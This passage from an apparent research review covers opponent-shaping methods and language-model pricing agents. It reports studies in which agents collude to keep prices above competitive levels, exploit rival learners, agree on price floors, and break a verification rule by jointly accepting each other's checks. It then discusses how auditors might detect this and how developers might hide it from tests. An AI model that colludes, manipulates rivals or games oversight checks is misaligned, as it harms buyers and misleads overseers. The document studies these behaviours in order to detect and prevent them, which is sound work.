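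However, the five companies shared one set of parameters, and so did the three investors. Duque and colleagues found that sharing made training more stable. Separate firms would not share parameters, so the study is better evidence that the method works with several agents than that it would work between competitors.

### DUOS, a learned update rule

M-FOS and Shaper learn how to behave while a rival learns. DUOS, a 2026 method described in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, learns an update rule instead. One network holds the agent's policy, and a second network revises that policy after every 20-round match. The second network's weights stay fixed when DUOS is in use.

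For each of the five situations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the second network receives how often the situation arose, how often the rival cooperated in it, the agent's own probability of cooperating, and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's payoff table, but not the rival's parameters, policy, learning rule or rewards. It outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. For a seller, the equivalent inputs would be price records and an estimate of its own profit at each combination of prices.

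The training was less restricted. The researchers calculated the exact value of each policy against the opponent's policy, and adjusted the rule to raise that value over series of 100 matches. The opponents in the first stage were:

| Opponent | Share of training |
|---|---|
| Another copy of DUOS | 40% |
| Naive learner | 40% |
| Almost always cooperates | 10% |
| Almost always defects | 10% |

In each of six further rounds, the researchers trained a new opponent to exploit the current rule, added it to the mixture and continued training. In matching pennies, this cut a measure of DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, but it had no clear effect on DUOS's score in the prisoner's dilemma.

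When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, the training credited both agents with the mean of their two values, so in those matches it was trained to maximise the joint payoff, which in a market would be joint profit. The cooperation between copies is therefore much less surprising, and doesn't show that self-interested training would produce the same result. A software supplier with several clients in one market could have a commercial reason to train its product this way.

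The tests paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. A naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in about half the rounds at first and in 93 percent by the end, while DUOS cooperated in only 16 percent. When the researchers froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14 percent of rounds. DUOS was therefore steering its rival by changing its own policy over time. Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93 percent of rounds, and copies from different training runs behaved similarly.

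DUOS then competed in tournaments in five games. It came first in the prisoner's dilemma, second in matching pennies, third in chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in Stag Hunt. In chicken and Stag Hunt, it used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Four methods played all five games. On a scale where the best method in each game scores 1 and the worst 0, their averages were 0.82 for DUOS, 0.71 for Shaper, 0.61 for M-FOS and 0.39 for naive learning.

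For collusion, the results of matches between different shaping methods matter more than these rankings. The table shows average payoffs per round over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma. In these matches, LOLA had to infer its rival's policy from the rival's moves.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS | LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
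| DUOS | Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| DUOS | Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| DUOS | M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Shaper | LOLA | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| M-FOS | Shaper | 1.42 | 1.35 |

Most pairs of different shaping methods did worse than two players choosing at random, who would average 2.25 each. Of the pairs in the table, only the pair of DUOS and LOLA came close to cooperating. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners, which probably taught them to exploit rather than reciprocate. Two firms that independently bought different shaping products could therefore compete quite hard.

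DUOS also failed to shape its opponents in the Coin Game, the most complex game. The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to adjust the policy for each one separately, so the version used there could only scale an ordinary policy-gradient step up or down. It learned to leave the step almost unchanged, which made it a naive learner. A pricing game with 225 situations and 15 prices might require a similar compromise.

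### Cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning

All of these methods include a mechanism for shaping, such as an extra term or a long outer game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without one in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far. Language models are the best-known example, but these agents were much smaller networks that took the moves and rewards of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input.

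Each agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy defined by five cooperation probabilities, drawn at random for each game. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work this out from the moves.

The researchers trained the agents in two ways. The first was advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient method that treats other agents as part of the environment. The second, a new method called predictive policy improvement, uses the sequence model as a simulator. Before each move, the agent plays out possible continuations in the model to estimate the value $\hat{Q}$ of each action, and then chooses according to

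$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\hat{Q}(h,a)},$$

where *h* is the history of the game, *p* is the model's own prediction of what it will do, and β determines how strongly the estimated values count. The researchers then retrain the model on the games it has played, so that its predictions absorb the improvement. Agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other.

Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead:

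- **Revealing the opponent.** At the start of each game, the researchers gave the agent the fixed strategy's five probabilities, or told it that it was facing another learning agent.
- **Removing the fixed strategies.** Agents trained only against another learning agent, without the varied opponents or the initial training on games between random strategies.

Cooperation thus depended on agents having to identify varied opponents from their behaviour. An agent that can do this changes its own behaviour during a game as it learns about its opponent, while its weights stay the same. This in-context adaptation looks to the other player like a naive learner that updates very quickly. A naive learner might need hundreds of games to find its best response to a new opponent, but a sequence model can find it within one.

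Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. An agent that had trained only against fixed strategies found good responses to several of them within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, as shaping agents do when they train against naive learners. When two such extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within each game and then in their weights.

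The agents therefore adapt within a game, which allows others to steer them, while training over many games teaches them to steer others. This also suggests why revealing the opponent ruined cooperation. An agent that knows it faces another learner doesn't need to adapt to it during the game, so the other learner can't steer it.

Of the results from these methods, this one matters most for collusion. A firm that wants robust pricing software has good reason to train it against many different simulated competitors, even if it doesn't intend to shape its rivals. If the simulator also includes other learning agents, the training has both elements that Weis and colleagues used, and a test for LOLA-style terms in the code would find none.

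But this was a game with two actions and no random demand. The agents that cooperated had also trained against each other. Agents from different firms would first meet in the market, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would cooperate there. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners lost most of their profit gain when they met unfamiliar partners. Sequence models might do better because they are trained to adapt to such partners.

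### A small language model as the shaper

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether one language model can steer another's training, using a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, and each moved by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive player's prompt contained the rules and the previous round's moves, and PPO updated that player's weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The shaper's weights changed only after five episodes, so it could learn to take the rival's updates into account.

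After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive players | Shaper | Its naive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered payoffs | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

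In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up almost always defecting while its rival almost always cooperated. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for long enough to keep the rival cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. The rival's final payoff was much lower than the 1.00 it would have received from mutual defection. A plausible reason it kept cooperating is that a model that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it has little chance to learn that defecting brings a higher payoff.

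The shaper succeeded against rivals that initially cooperated 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. An otherwise naive player that could read a summary of the current episode could not shape its rival, so the extra information alone did not produce the effect.

The two players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma only when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. With ordinary payoffs, the shaper exploited the other player. The equivalent in the two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market is a rival that always charges 1.92 and a shaper that always undercuts it at 1.47. The profit gain Δ would be only about 18 percent, compared with 73 percent under the extortion strategy described earlier. Buyers would pay more than under competition, but most of the shaper's extra profit would come at its rival's expense.

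The study did not pair two shapers or allow conversation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, which is closer to what two colluding sellers would need.

Steering a rival model's weights also works only if the rival retrains on its own interactions. A firm that rents a language model from a large provider usually doesn't retrain it after every week of sales. A competitor could then influence the model only through its input, such as the history of prices, so in-context adaptation is the more relevant route for such firms.

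### Obstacles for competing firms

The methods differ most in what they need once they face a real rival:

| Method | Needs in training | Needs in use |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Simulated rivals that keep learning | Both policies, or past play and both players' rewards |
| Shaper | Simulated rivals that keep learning | Its own record of play |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Both players' rewards | Past play, plus the rival's rewards if it keeps learning |
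| DUOS | Both policies, to calculate exact values | Past play and its own payoffs |
| Sequence models | Other learners and varied fixed strategies | Its own record of play |
| ShapeLLM | A rival that retrains between episodes | Past play and the payoff table |

Shaping a rival no longer requires access to its weights or knowledge of its learning rule. Once deployed, Shaper, DUOS and the sequence models also work without seeing the rival's rewards. None of these methods uses second derivatives, which made LOLA noisy and computationally demanding. A firm with a good market simulator could train any of them.

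The simulator is harder to obtain because it has to reproduce both how buyers respond to prices and how competitors' software changes over time. DUOS coped with a naive learner that learned faster than any it had trained against, which is encouraging for a firm that has to guess how its competitors' software learns. But that learner followed exact gradients in a game without noise. A competitor that retrains on noisy sales data, changes its settings or replaces its software would be much harder to predict.

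Steering a rival's weights also takes time. Over a series of 50 matches, the rival updates about 50 times, which would take about a year if it retrained weekly. DUOS already led the prisoner's dilemma tournament after 10 matches, though with a lower average score than after 50, so some benefit could arrive within months. In-context adaptation could be much faster because it doesn't require retraining.

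The choice of partner may be the biggest remaining obstacle to collusion. The methods are good at exploiting naive learners, and some cooperate well with copies of themselves or with agents they have trained alongside, but different shaping methods mostly failed to cooperate with each other. Competing firms could avoid this problem without any agreement by buying the same product, and copies of DUOS cooperated even when trained separately.

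## Evidence from language-model agents

Firms that rent a language model seldom retrain it, so a rival that wants to steer the model has to do so through something else that changes while the model is in use.

### What adapts after deployment

| What changes | Who changes it | How a rival could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Context, such as recent prices and sales | The market, every round | Through its own prices, which the model reads in the next round |
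| Memory, such as plans and notes | The model, as play goes on | By behaving so that the model notes down a particular lesson |
| Standing instructions | The firm or an automatic optimiser, occasionally | Through the market records that the firm or optimiser works from |
| Weights | The firm or provider, through further training | Only if the training data include its dealings with the model |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gave each seller a table of the last 20 rounds, plus a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each that the model had written the round before. A price cut drops out of the table after 20 rounds, but a model that has noted that undercutting starts a price war can keep copying that note forward. A rival could therefore try to shape the model by passing up chances to undercut it until the model writes in its notes that high prices are safe.

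None of the pricing experiments below retrains a model during play. If the instructions don't change either, the model's response to any given history stays the same, apart from random sampling. Strictly speaking, a rival that predicts this response is predicting a fixed policy, but Weis and colleagues' agents still learned to steer in-context adaptation. The key question in each experiment is whether a seller set its price to influence how its rivals would behave many rounds later, or only reacted to the prices it saw.

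### From two GPT-4 sellers to mixed markets

Later pricing experiments mostly build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. They put two GPT-4 sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds and told each to maximise its long-run profit. By Lee's account, the sellers quickly reached supracompetitive prices without communicating. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how much they colluded, and their written plans suggested that concern about price wars was one reason.

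Newer models don't always collude. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, could not repeat the experiment because the provider had retired the original models. They gave a similar prompt to models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2 families and found no collusion from most starting prices.

Lee tested four models, each from its provider's cheapest tier, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Four sellers competed in a larger version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models did not know the demand function and could not communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

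| Sellers | Price | Profit gain Δ | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
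| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Most runs that settled did so within 30 rounds, little more than a day of hourly pricing. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners reached only 56 percent with four sellers, after far longer training. If cheap language models can do this without training for the task, a low-price baseline becomes harder to justify in comparisons with shaping agents.

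In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many buyers left the market. The negative figure for these sellers therefore does not mean that they competed. The model was GPT-5-nano, which mostly went straight to the competitive price in Luo and colleagues' study. That study's market had two sellers and four permitted prices, while Lee's had four sellers who could charge anything from 0 to 5. The same model can evidently price competitively or far too high depending on the set-up.

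The market with one seller of each kind is probably the most relevant to firms that choose their software independently. Half of its runs ended near the competitive price and only three near the monopoly level. Its profit gain was well below the 40 percent average for markets with a single model, although the difference is only borderline significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. All the mixed markets together averaged 31 percent, which was not significantly different from 40 percent. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two sellers chose quantities, and pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

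### High prices that sellers rarely defend

Gemini seems to raise prices in mixed markets because it starts higher, opening at 3.00 in every run while Claude always opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds until the sellers largely stopped adjusting them, so a market that started higher usually ended higher.

This has the same effect as shaping, since Gemini's rivals end up charging more. But Gemini chose the same opening price whoever it faced, before seeing how they behaved. That price could be a deliberate signal or the model's default guess at a reasonable price. It was also not very profitable for Gemini. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini's price settled at an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek's at 1.79. DeepSeek's profit exceeded Gemini's by 28 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

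Lee also recorded how often sellers cut their own price in the round after a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent. The table shows the results.

| Model | Rounds 2–30 | Rounds 31–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% |

Once prices had settled, rivals did not respond to most undercutting in the next round. With three rivals at the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for as long as they don't respond. The sellers may have kept prices high mainly because they seldom tried anything else. But most of the observed cuts may have been small. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Lee did not force a seller to make a large cut, which could have provoked a stronger response.

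The models' notes show some anticipation of rivals' moves. The phrase "price war" appeared in 53 percent of DeepSeek's entries and 26 percent of Gemini's. A seller that holds its price to avoid a price war is predicting its rivals' next moves, but it doesn't have to predict how their behaviour will change over time or try to influence that change. Lee also treats the notes as descriptions, not as evidence of what caused a price, because a model's stated reasons can differ from the process that produced its answer.

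### Instructing a model to anticipate

Luo and colleagues varied the instructions directly, treating the choice of strategy as a game in which each firm picks an instruction and a record of earlier play to give its model. Two sellers with equal costs, both using GPT-5-mini, played for 50 rounds.

One instruction was to choose a strategy that would be profitable even if the other seller learned a best response to it, which is close to the reasoning of a Stackelberg leader. Another was a suggestion to predict the rival's current strategy and respond to it as well as possible, which is closer to what a follower does. The earlier play was against another language model, a Q-learner that colluded robustly, or tit-for-tat.

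The score in the table is a seller's average profit against all six strategies, on the same scale as the profit gain Δ.

| Instruction | Earlier play shown | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the rival and respond | Against tit-for-tat | 36.8 |
| None | Against a Q-learner | 25.6 |
| Prepare for a best response | Against a Q-learner | 15.1 |
| Predict the rival and respond | Against a language model | 14.5 |
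| None | None | 10.8 |
| Prepare for a best response | Against a language model | 10.8 |

Firms would choose only the top two strategies in equilibrium. Sellers using either one earned close to the monopoly profit, whether their competitor used the same strategy or the other one.

The leader-like instruction did not help. Among sellers that had seen play against the Q-learner, it lowered the score from 25.6 to 15.1, a difference larger than the margins of error. The record of earlier play had a stronger effect. Sellers told to predict their rival scored 36.8 if they had seen play against tit-for-tat, but 14.5 if they had seen play against another language model.

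This is weak evidence against the idea that anticipation promotes collusion, since GPT-5-mini may not have been able to follow the instruction, which required predicting how a rival would respond to each strategy the model might adopt. The instruction's requirement of robustness could also lead a cautious model to charge the competitive price.

The seller with the top score behaved in a way that resembles shaping. After long periods of competition, it kept trying the high price, and two of the other strategies gradually followed it back to cooperation. It accepted lower profits for a while and earned more later. But the model had been shown a history in which tit-for-tat copied its price, so it might have been repeating what had worked before. The seller with no instruction and no history could also exploit it. A seller that raised its price only when this was likely to influence its rival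 should have been harder to exploit.

Luo and colleagues also ran this kind of contest between separately trained Q-learners. When firms chose their strategies well, the learners could reach a profit gain of about 70 percent within 10,000 rounds, or three months of repricing every 15 minutes. Collusion did not last when one seller's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1. In both cases, the Q-learners updated in response to profits without modelling each other's learning.

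### Rewriting the prompt after each market

Automatic prompt optimisation comes closest to the repeated updating that LOLA assumes. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) ran pairs of sellers through several simulated markets, then gave the records to another language model, which rewrote the sellers' strategic advice. The sellers played again with the new advice, and the cycle repeated for three rounds. Tian instructed the optimising model to give only general guidance and not to turn the prompt into a secret channel.

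The sellers charged supracompetitive prices even without added advice. Optimising the advice did not significantly change their total profit, but it made prices steadier and divided profits more evenly, so each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly benchmark. The evidence for improvement in this measure between the start and the third round is modest (p = 0.03). The advice was to keep relative discounts stable, avoid exact ties and look for the highest prices buyers would accept. It also worked in markets with different demand that were not used in the optimisation.

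But a single optimiser wrote one prompt for both sellers, using both sellers' histories and private notes, so the sellers did not update against each other. Competing firms could end up in this arrangement if they bought pricing software from one supplier that improved it with all its clients' data. That would be closer to the hub-and-spoke arrangements that competition lawyers already worry about than to tacit collusion between independent learners.

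A test of opponent shaping would give each seller its own optimiser, with access only to that seller's records. One optimiser could then predict how the other would rewrite its seller's prompt after a particular run of prices, and choose its own advice accordingly. Tian's experiment shows that rewriting prompts can improve coordination, but not whether two optimisers with opposing interests would achieve the same result.

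### Copies of one model

Agents built on the same model may coordinate without steering each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

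Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion, but does not report profits, the number of runs or a competitive benchmark for the game. Matching prices alone do not show collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence. They resemble the findings of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. Agents that can agree on a price have little need to influence how a rival learns.

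Anthropic's explanation is that identical models tend to act alike in similar situations. In another of its experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. The deterministic bandits studied by Douglas and colleagues colluded for a similar reason. But similarity doesn't always favour cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

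### New partners and wiped memories

Language models may keep colluding after they switch partners, unlike the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this in a task where two agents verify each other's work, not in a pricing game.

Each agent checks a piece of code, then accepts or rejects its partner's check. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the partner's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, and the agents can exchange only a few hundred, so the rules always require them to reject. But the agents earn points for correctly judging whether the partner checked the code properly, and accepting usually earns the points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

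For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents once they had started to collude, then resumed each history with one thing changed. The first three rows of the table show the share of episodes in which both agents accepted. The last two show how often an individual agent accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
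| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced: remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced: newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The behaviour therefore depended much more on an agent's memory than on its current partner. Deleting only part of the memory usually did not stop it, except in GPT-6-Luna, which went back to following the rule once it lost its past conversations. Those conversations include the partner's messages, so a partner had helped write the part of the memory that sustained the behaviour. Lifting the limit on messages made it possible to follow the rule and immediately ended the collusion in all three models.

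Replacing one agent only interrupted collusion if the reward continued. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder colluded again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, while pairs of new agents colluded within five episodes in 2 of 15 runs. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, whether or not either agent had experience. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs when the replacement was a different model.

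The experienced agents did not need to shape the newcomers to produce this. Like other fresh agents, the newcomers learned from the reward to accept, and their partners were already accepting. An experienced seller in a market would have a harder time, because a seller that keeps its price high loses customers to a cheaper newcomer, and the verification task has no equivalent of undercutting. Cahyono also tried a pricing game with GPT-6-Luna, but fresh sellers did not start out competitively, so it was impossible to tell a persistent habit from the model's normal behaviour.

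### Telling anticipation from reaction

None of these studies identifies opponent shaping as the cause of high prices or other collusion. ShapeLLM showed that a model can learn to steer another model's training, but its developers trained it to do this in simple games. An ordinary language model's ability to do something similar in a market would depend partly on how well it could infer what its rival is learning.

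*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured this ability in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, which is equivalent to matching pennies. The models played against programs that form beliefs about their opponent's next move and update them by known rules. Some of these programs model the opponent as learning about them too. The researchers could look up each program's beliefs and the exact probability of its next move at any point.

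They used three kinds of test:

- **Live play** measures how many points the model wins. A model can do well here by spotting simple patterns in past moves.
- **Forecasts from a fixed history** measure how accurately the model predicts the opponent's next move. The history is a recording, so the model's own choices can't affect it.
- **Supplied information** shows whether the model can use the opponent's true beliefs when it doesn't have to infer them.

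Success in live play was weak evidence of the other abilities. Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves improved its results against one of the more sophisticated programs in both roles. But on a small set of recorded games, the trained model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always predicting a probability of 50 percent.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, was also better at using information about its opponent's beliefs than at inferring those beliefs. When the researchers supplied the beliefs, GPT-5.4 made the best choice in 96 percent of 54 decisions, up from 67 percent without them. When it had to infer them from past moves, its error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 that would result from always answering 50 percent.

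These beliefs are what the opponent expects the model to do next. A shaping agent needs to know them because its own moves change those expectations, and so change how the opponent behaves. If GPT-5.4 has similar difficulty in markets, it is unlikely to be shaping its rivals precisely. Newer models may do better, and pricing may be easier than hide-and-seek because a rival that gains from cooperation has less reason to be unpredictable.

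Similar tests would work for sellers. Researchers could pause a recorded market and ask a model what its rival will charge in the next round and 20 rounds later, both if the model cuts its price and if it doesn't. The recording would have to include periods when the rival's behaviour was changing, because in a settled market, predicting the same price as last time is nearly always right. Researchers could also show the model its rival's private plan and see whether the model changes its own prices.

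Forecasts alone wouldn't show that a seller was trying to influence its rival. Researchers could test for this by having the model play against a rival that replays recorded prices, and telling the model so. A seller has no reason to give up profit to shape a rival that can't react. If the model still charged just as much when a lower price would earn more, its high prices would need another explanation, such as a default guess or a habit from earlier play.

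## What developers and regulators can detect or prevent

A researcher can pause a simulated market, replace one seller with a recording of its behavior, and run the market again. A regulator has only the records it can obtain from firms, and developers may not know what behavior their own training has produced. What regulators and developers can detect depends on which part of the software anticipates other agents' behavior.

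### Four kinds of access

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a range of access that an authority might have. At one extreme, the authority has the code, the training data and complete price histories. At the other, it has part of a price history. In between, it can present situations to the finished pricing policy and observe the resulting prices. The table below separates code from training logs because some shaping methods are detectable from the code and others from the logs. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work, not results of audits.

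| Access | LOLA | Learned update rule (DUOS) | In-context shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The shaping term itself | A reward that spans many of the rival's updates | Only the mix of training opponents |
| Training logs | The size of the shaping term at each step | Early losses that pay off once the rival has changed | Early losses that pay off once the rival has changed |
| Frozen policy | How it reacts to past prices, but not how it learned to | The same, because shaping stops when updating stops | The shaping itself, if the test rival adapts |
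| Market data | Prices, and perhaps sales | Prices, and perhaps sales | Prices, and perhaps sales |

LOLA is the easiest of these methods to find in code because its shaping term needs the derivative of the rival's gradient with respect to the seller's own parameters, which an ordinary learner does not use. But a reviewer who searched only for this derivative would miss Advantage Alignment, which doesn't use it. To detect DUOS, the reviewer would need the code that trained the update rule, because the code running in the market contains only a network that revises a policy. The sequence models of Weis and colleagues would be even harder to identify, since ordinary reinforcement learning produced them.

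*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) raises practical objections to code review: it requires costly experts, it can expose trade secrets, and a neural network's source code reveals little about how the network behaves.

An auditor could use training logs to see when a developer switched shaping off, as in the shape-then-cool schedule, but probably could not tell from the frozen policy alone. If LOLA leads a seller to a rule like tit-for-tat and the developer then removes the shaping term, the finished policy may be identical to one that another learner reached by a different route. This is an inference, and a large network's weights might preserve some evidence of how it was trained.

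Market data are the least informative evidence of collusion. In the linear pricing example, a price of 0.727 could come from two LOLA sellers, from sellers whose price experiments have a correlation of 0.25, or from two competitive sellers with a unit cost of 0.09 instead of zero. Bichler and colleagues warn that collusive price patterns can closely resemble equilibrium ones, especially in markets that keep changing. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) points out that high profits can have causes unrelated to coordination. It adds that realistic market models rarely settle at the one-shot equilibrium, so a failure to reach it does not prove collusion on its own.

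### The October 2026 audit of Q-learners

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* shows that an auditor can learn a lot from frozen policies and that a standard test can easily mislead. The study trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, then switched learning off. On average, prices had moved 67 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

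The researchers first repeated the original test by forcing one seller to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival almost always cut its price too. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 percent of pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92 percent. These results confirmed what Calvano and colleagues had found.

The researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, and the average fell from about 1.78 to 1.51 before recovering. The rival could in theory be following a rule that punishes any departure from the usual price, but a cartel has little reason to punish a competitor for charging more.

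The return to high prices has a mechanical explanation. When two sellers remember only one period and their policies are frozen, each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle into a repeating pattern. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same pattern, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even sellers with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained sellers. Training also shortened the return to about 5 periods, from 14.

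The researchers also calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen partner, taking its reactions into account. An agent could gain 17.5 percent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents had nothing to gain. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average loss of 0.2 percent from not playing a best response. The researchers believe this figure covers only a single change of price, after which the agent returns to its old strategy. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study, the gain from the best plan was 10.4 percent. The agents missed these gains because they never tried the plans that would have earned them.

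The agents also responded badly to real threats. When they faced a grim-trigger opponent that started out cooperating, 77 percent of them undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

Finally, the researchers paired agents from different training runs with learning turned off. Across 2,000 random pairings, the index of how far prices had risen towards monopoly fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a drop of 80 percent. Calvano and colleagues had left learning on in their version of this test. Because it was off here, the result shows that the agents carried very little of their coordination to a new partner.

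The new study seriously weakens the claim that Q-learners collude by punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues' agents responded to a small price cut by setting even lower prices, which looked like punishment, but prices in the new study also fell below their starting level after a forced increase. The rival's reaction still provides some deterrence because it makes the simplest price cut unprofitable. The 17.5 percent gain also assumes that the rival's strategy stays fixed while a competitor exploits it, which a real firm might not allow for long.

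The audit tested only tabular Q-learners. For shaping agents, re-matching would probably be the most useful part. Separately trained copies of DUOS cooperated with each other, so their coordination should survive a change of partner. Such coordination would suggest that each agent has a general strategy for dealing with rivals. It wouldn't prove shaping, since agents following a hand-written tit-for-tat rule would also keep coordinating. The auditor would also need to test the agents with their updates switched on, because DUOS largely stopped steering its rival once researchers froze its policy.

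### Mapping a pricing policy

Eschenbaum and Meylahn use the same fact about frozen policies to look for signs of collusion. They draw a map with a point for every pair of prices and an arrow from each point to the pair that follows. To see what collusion looks like on such a map, they reduce the market of Calvano and colleagues to three prices, which leaves nine points and 101 equilibria.

In the competitive example, all nine points lead directly to the pair in which both sellers charge the low price. In the collusive examples, a departure from the high price leads first to that low-price pair and then back up, so the pair is a bottleneck on every return path.

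Eschenbaum and Meylahn then measured the bottlenecks in 1,800 pairs of Q-learners trained with 15 prices. They also counted how many points led directly to the final pattern and how long the return took. All three measures had absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 with the profit gain Δ. An auditor could calculate the measures without knowing demand, costs or even which price each point represents.

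Correlations of this size leave more than half of the variation in Δ unexplained, so they are strong enough to select firms for a closer look but not to convict them. The October audit also suggests that a bottleneck is not always a punishment. The method also misses grim trigger strategies, in which play never returns to the high price after a deviation. The high price then forms a separate part of the map, and the measures cover only the largest part. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive in the three-price game, 27 contain a grim trigger strategy.

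An in-context shaper that reads 100 rounds of history can face far too many situations for an auditor to map. The auditor could test a sample, but Hartline and colleagues doubt that testing with simulated inputs can clear an algorithm of collusion. Real inputs may differ from the regulator's, and a developer could hide collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

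### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that works from the records a pricing algorithm keeps while in use. It measures calibrated regret, another name for swap regret, which they define as

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\left[u^t(\sigma(p))-u^t(p)\right]$$

Here πᵗ is the distribution the seller drew its price from in period *t*, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. The profit uᵗ(p) is what the seller would have earned at price *p* given what its rivals actually charged. A seller counts as non-collusive if R shrinks to zero over time.

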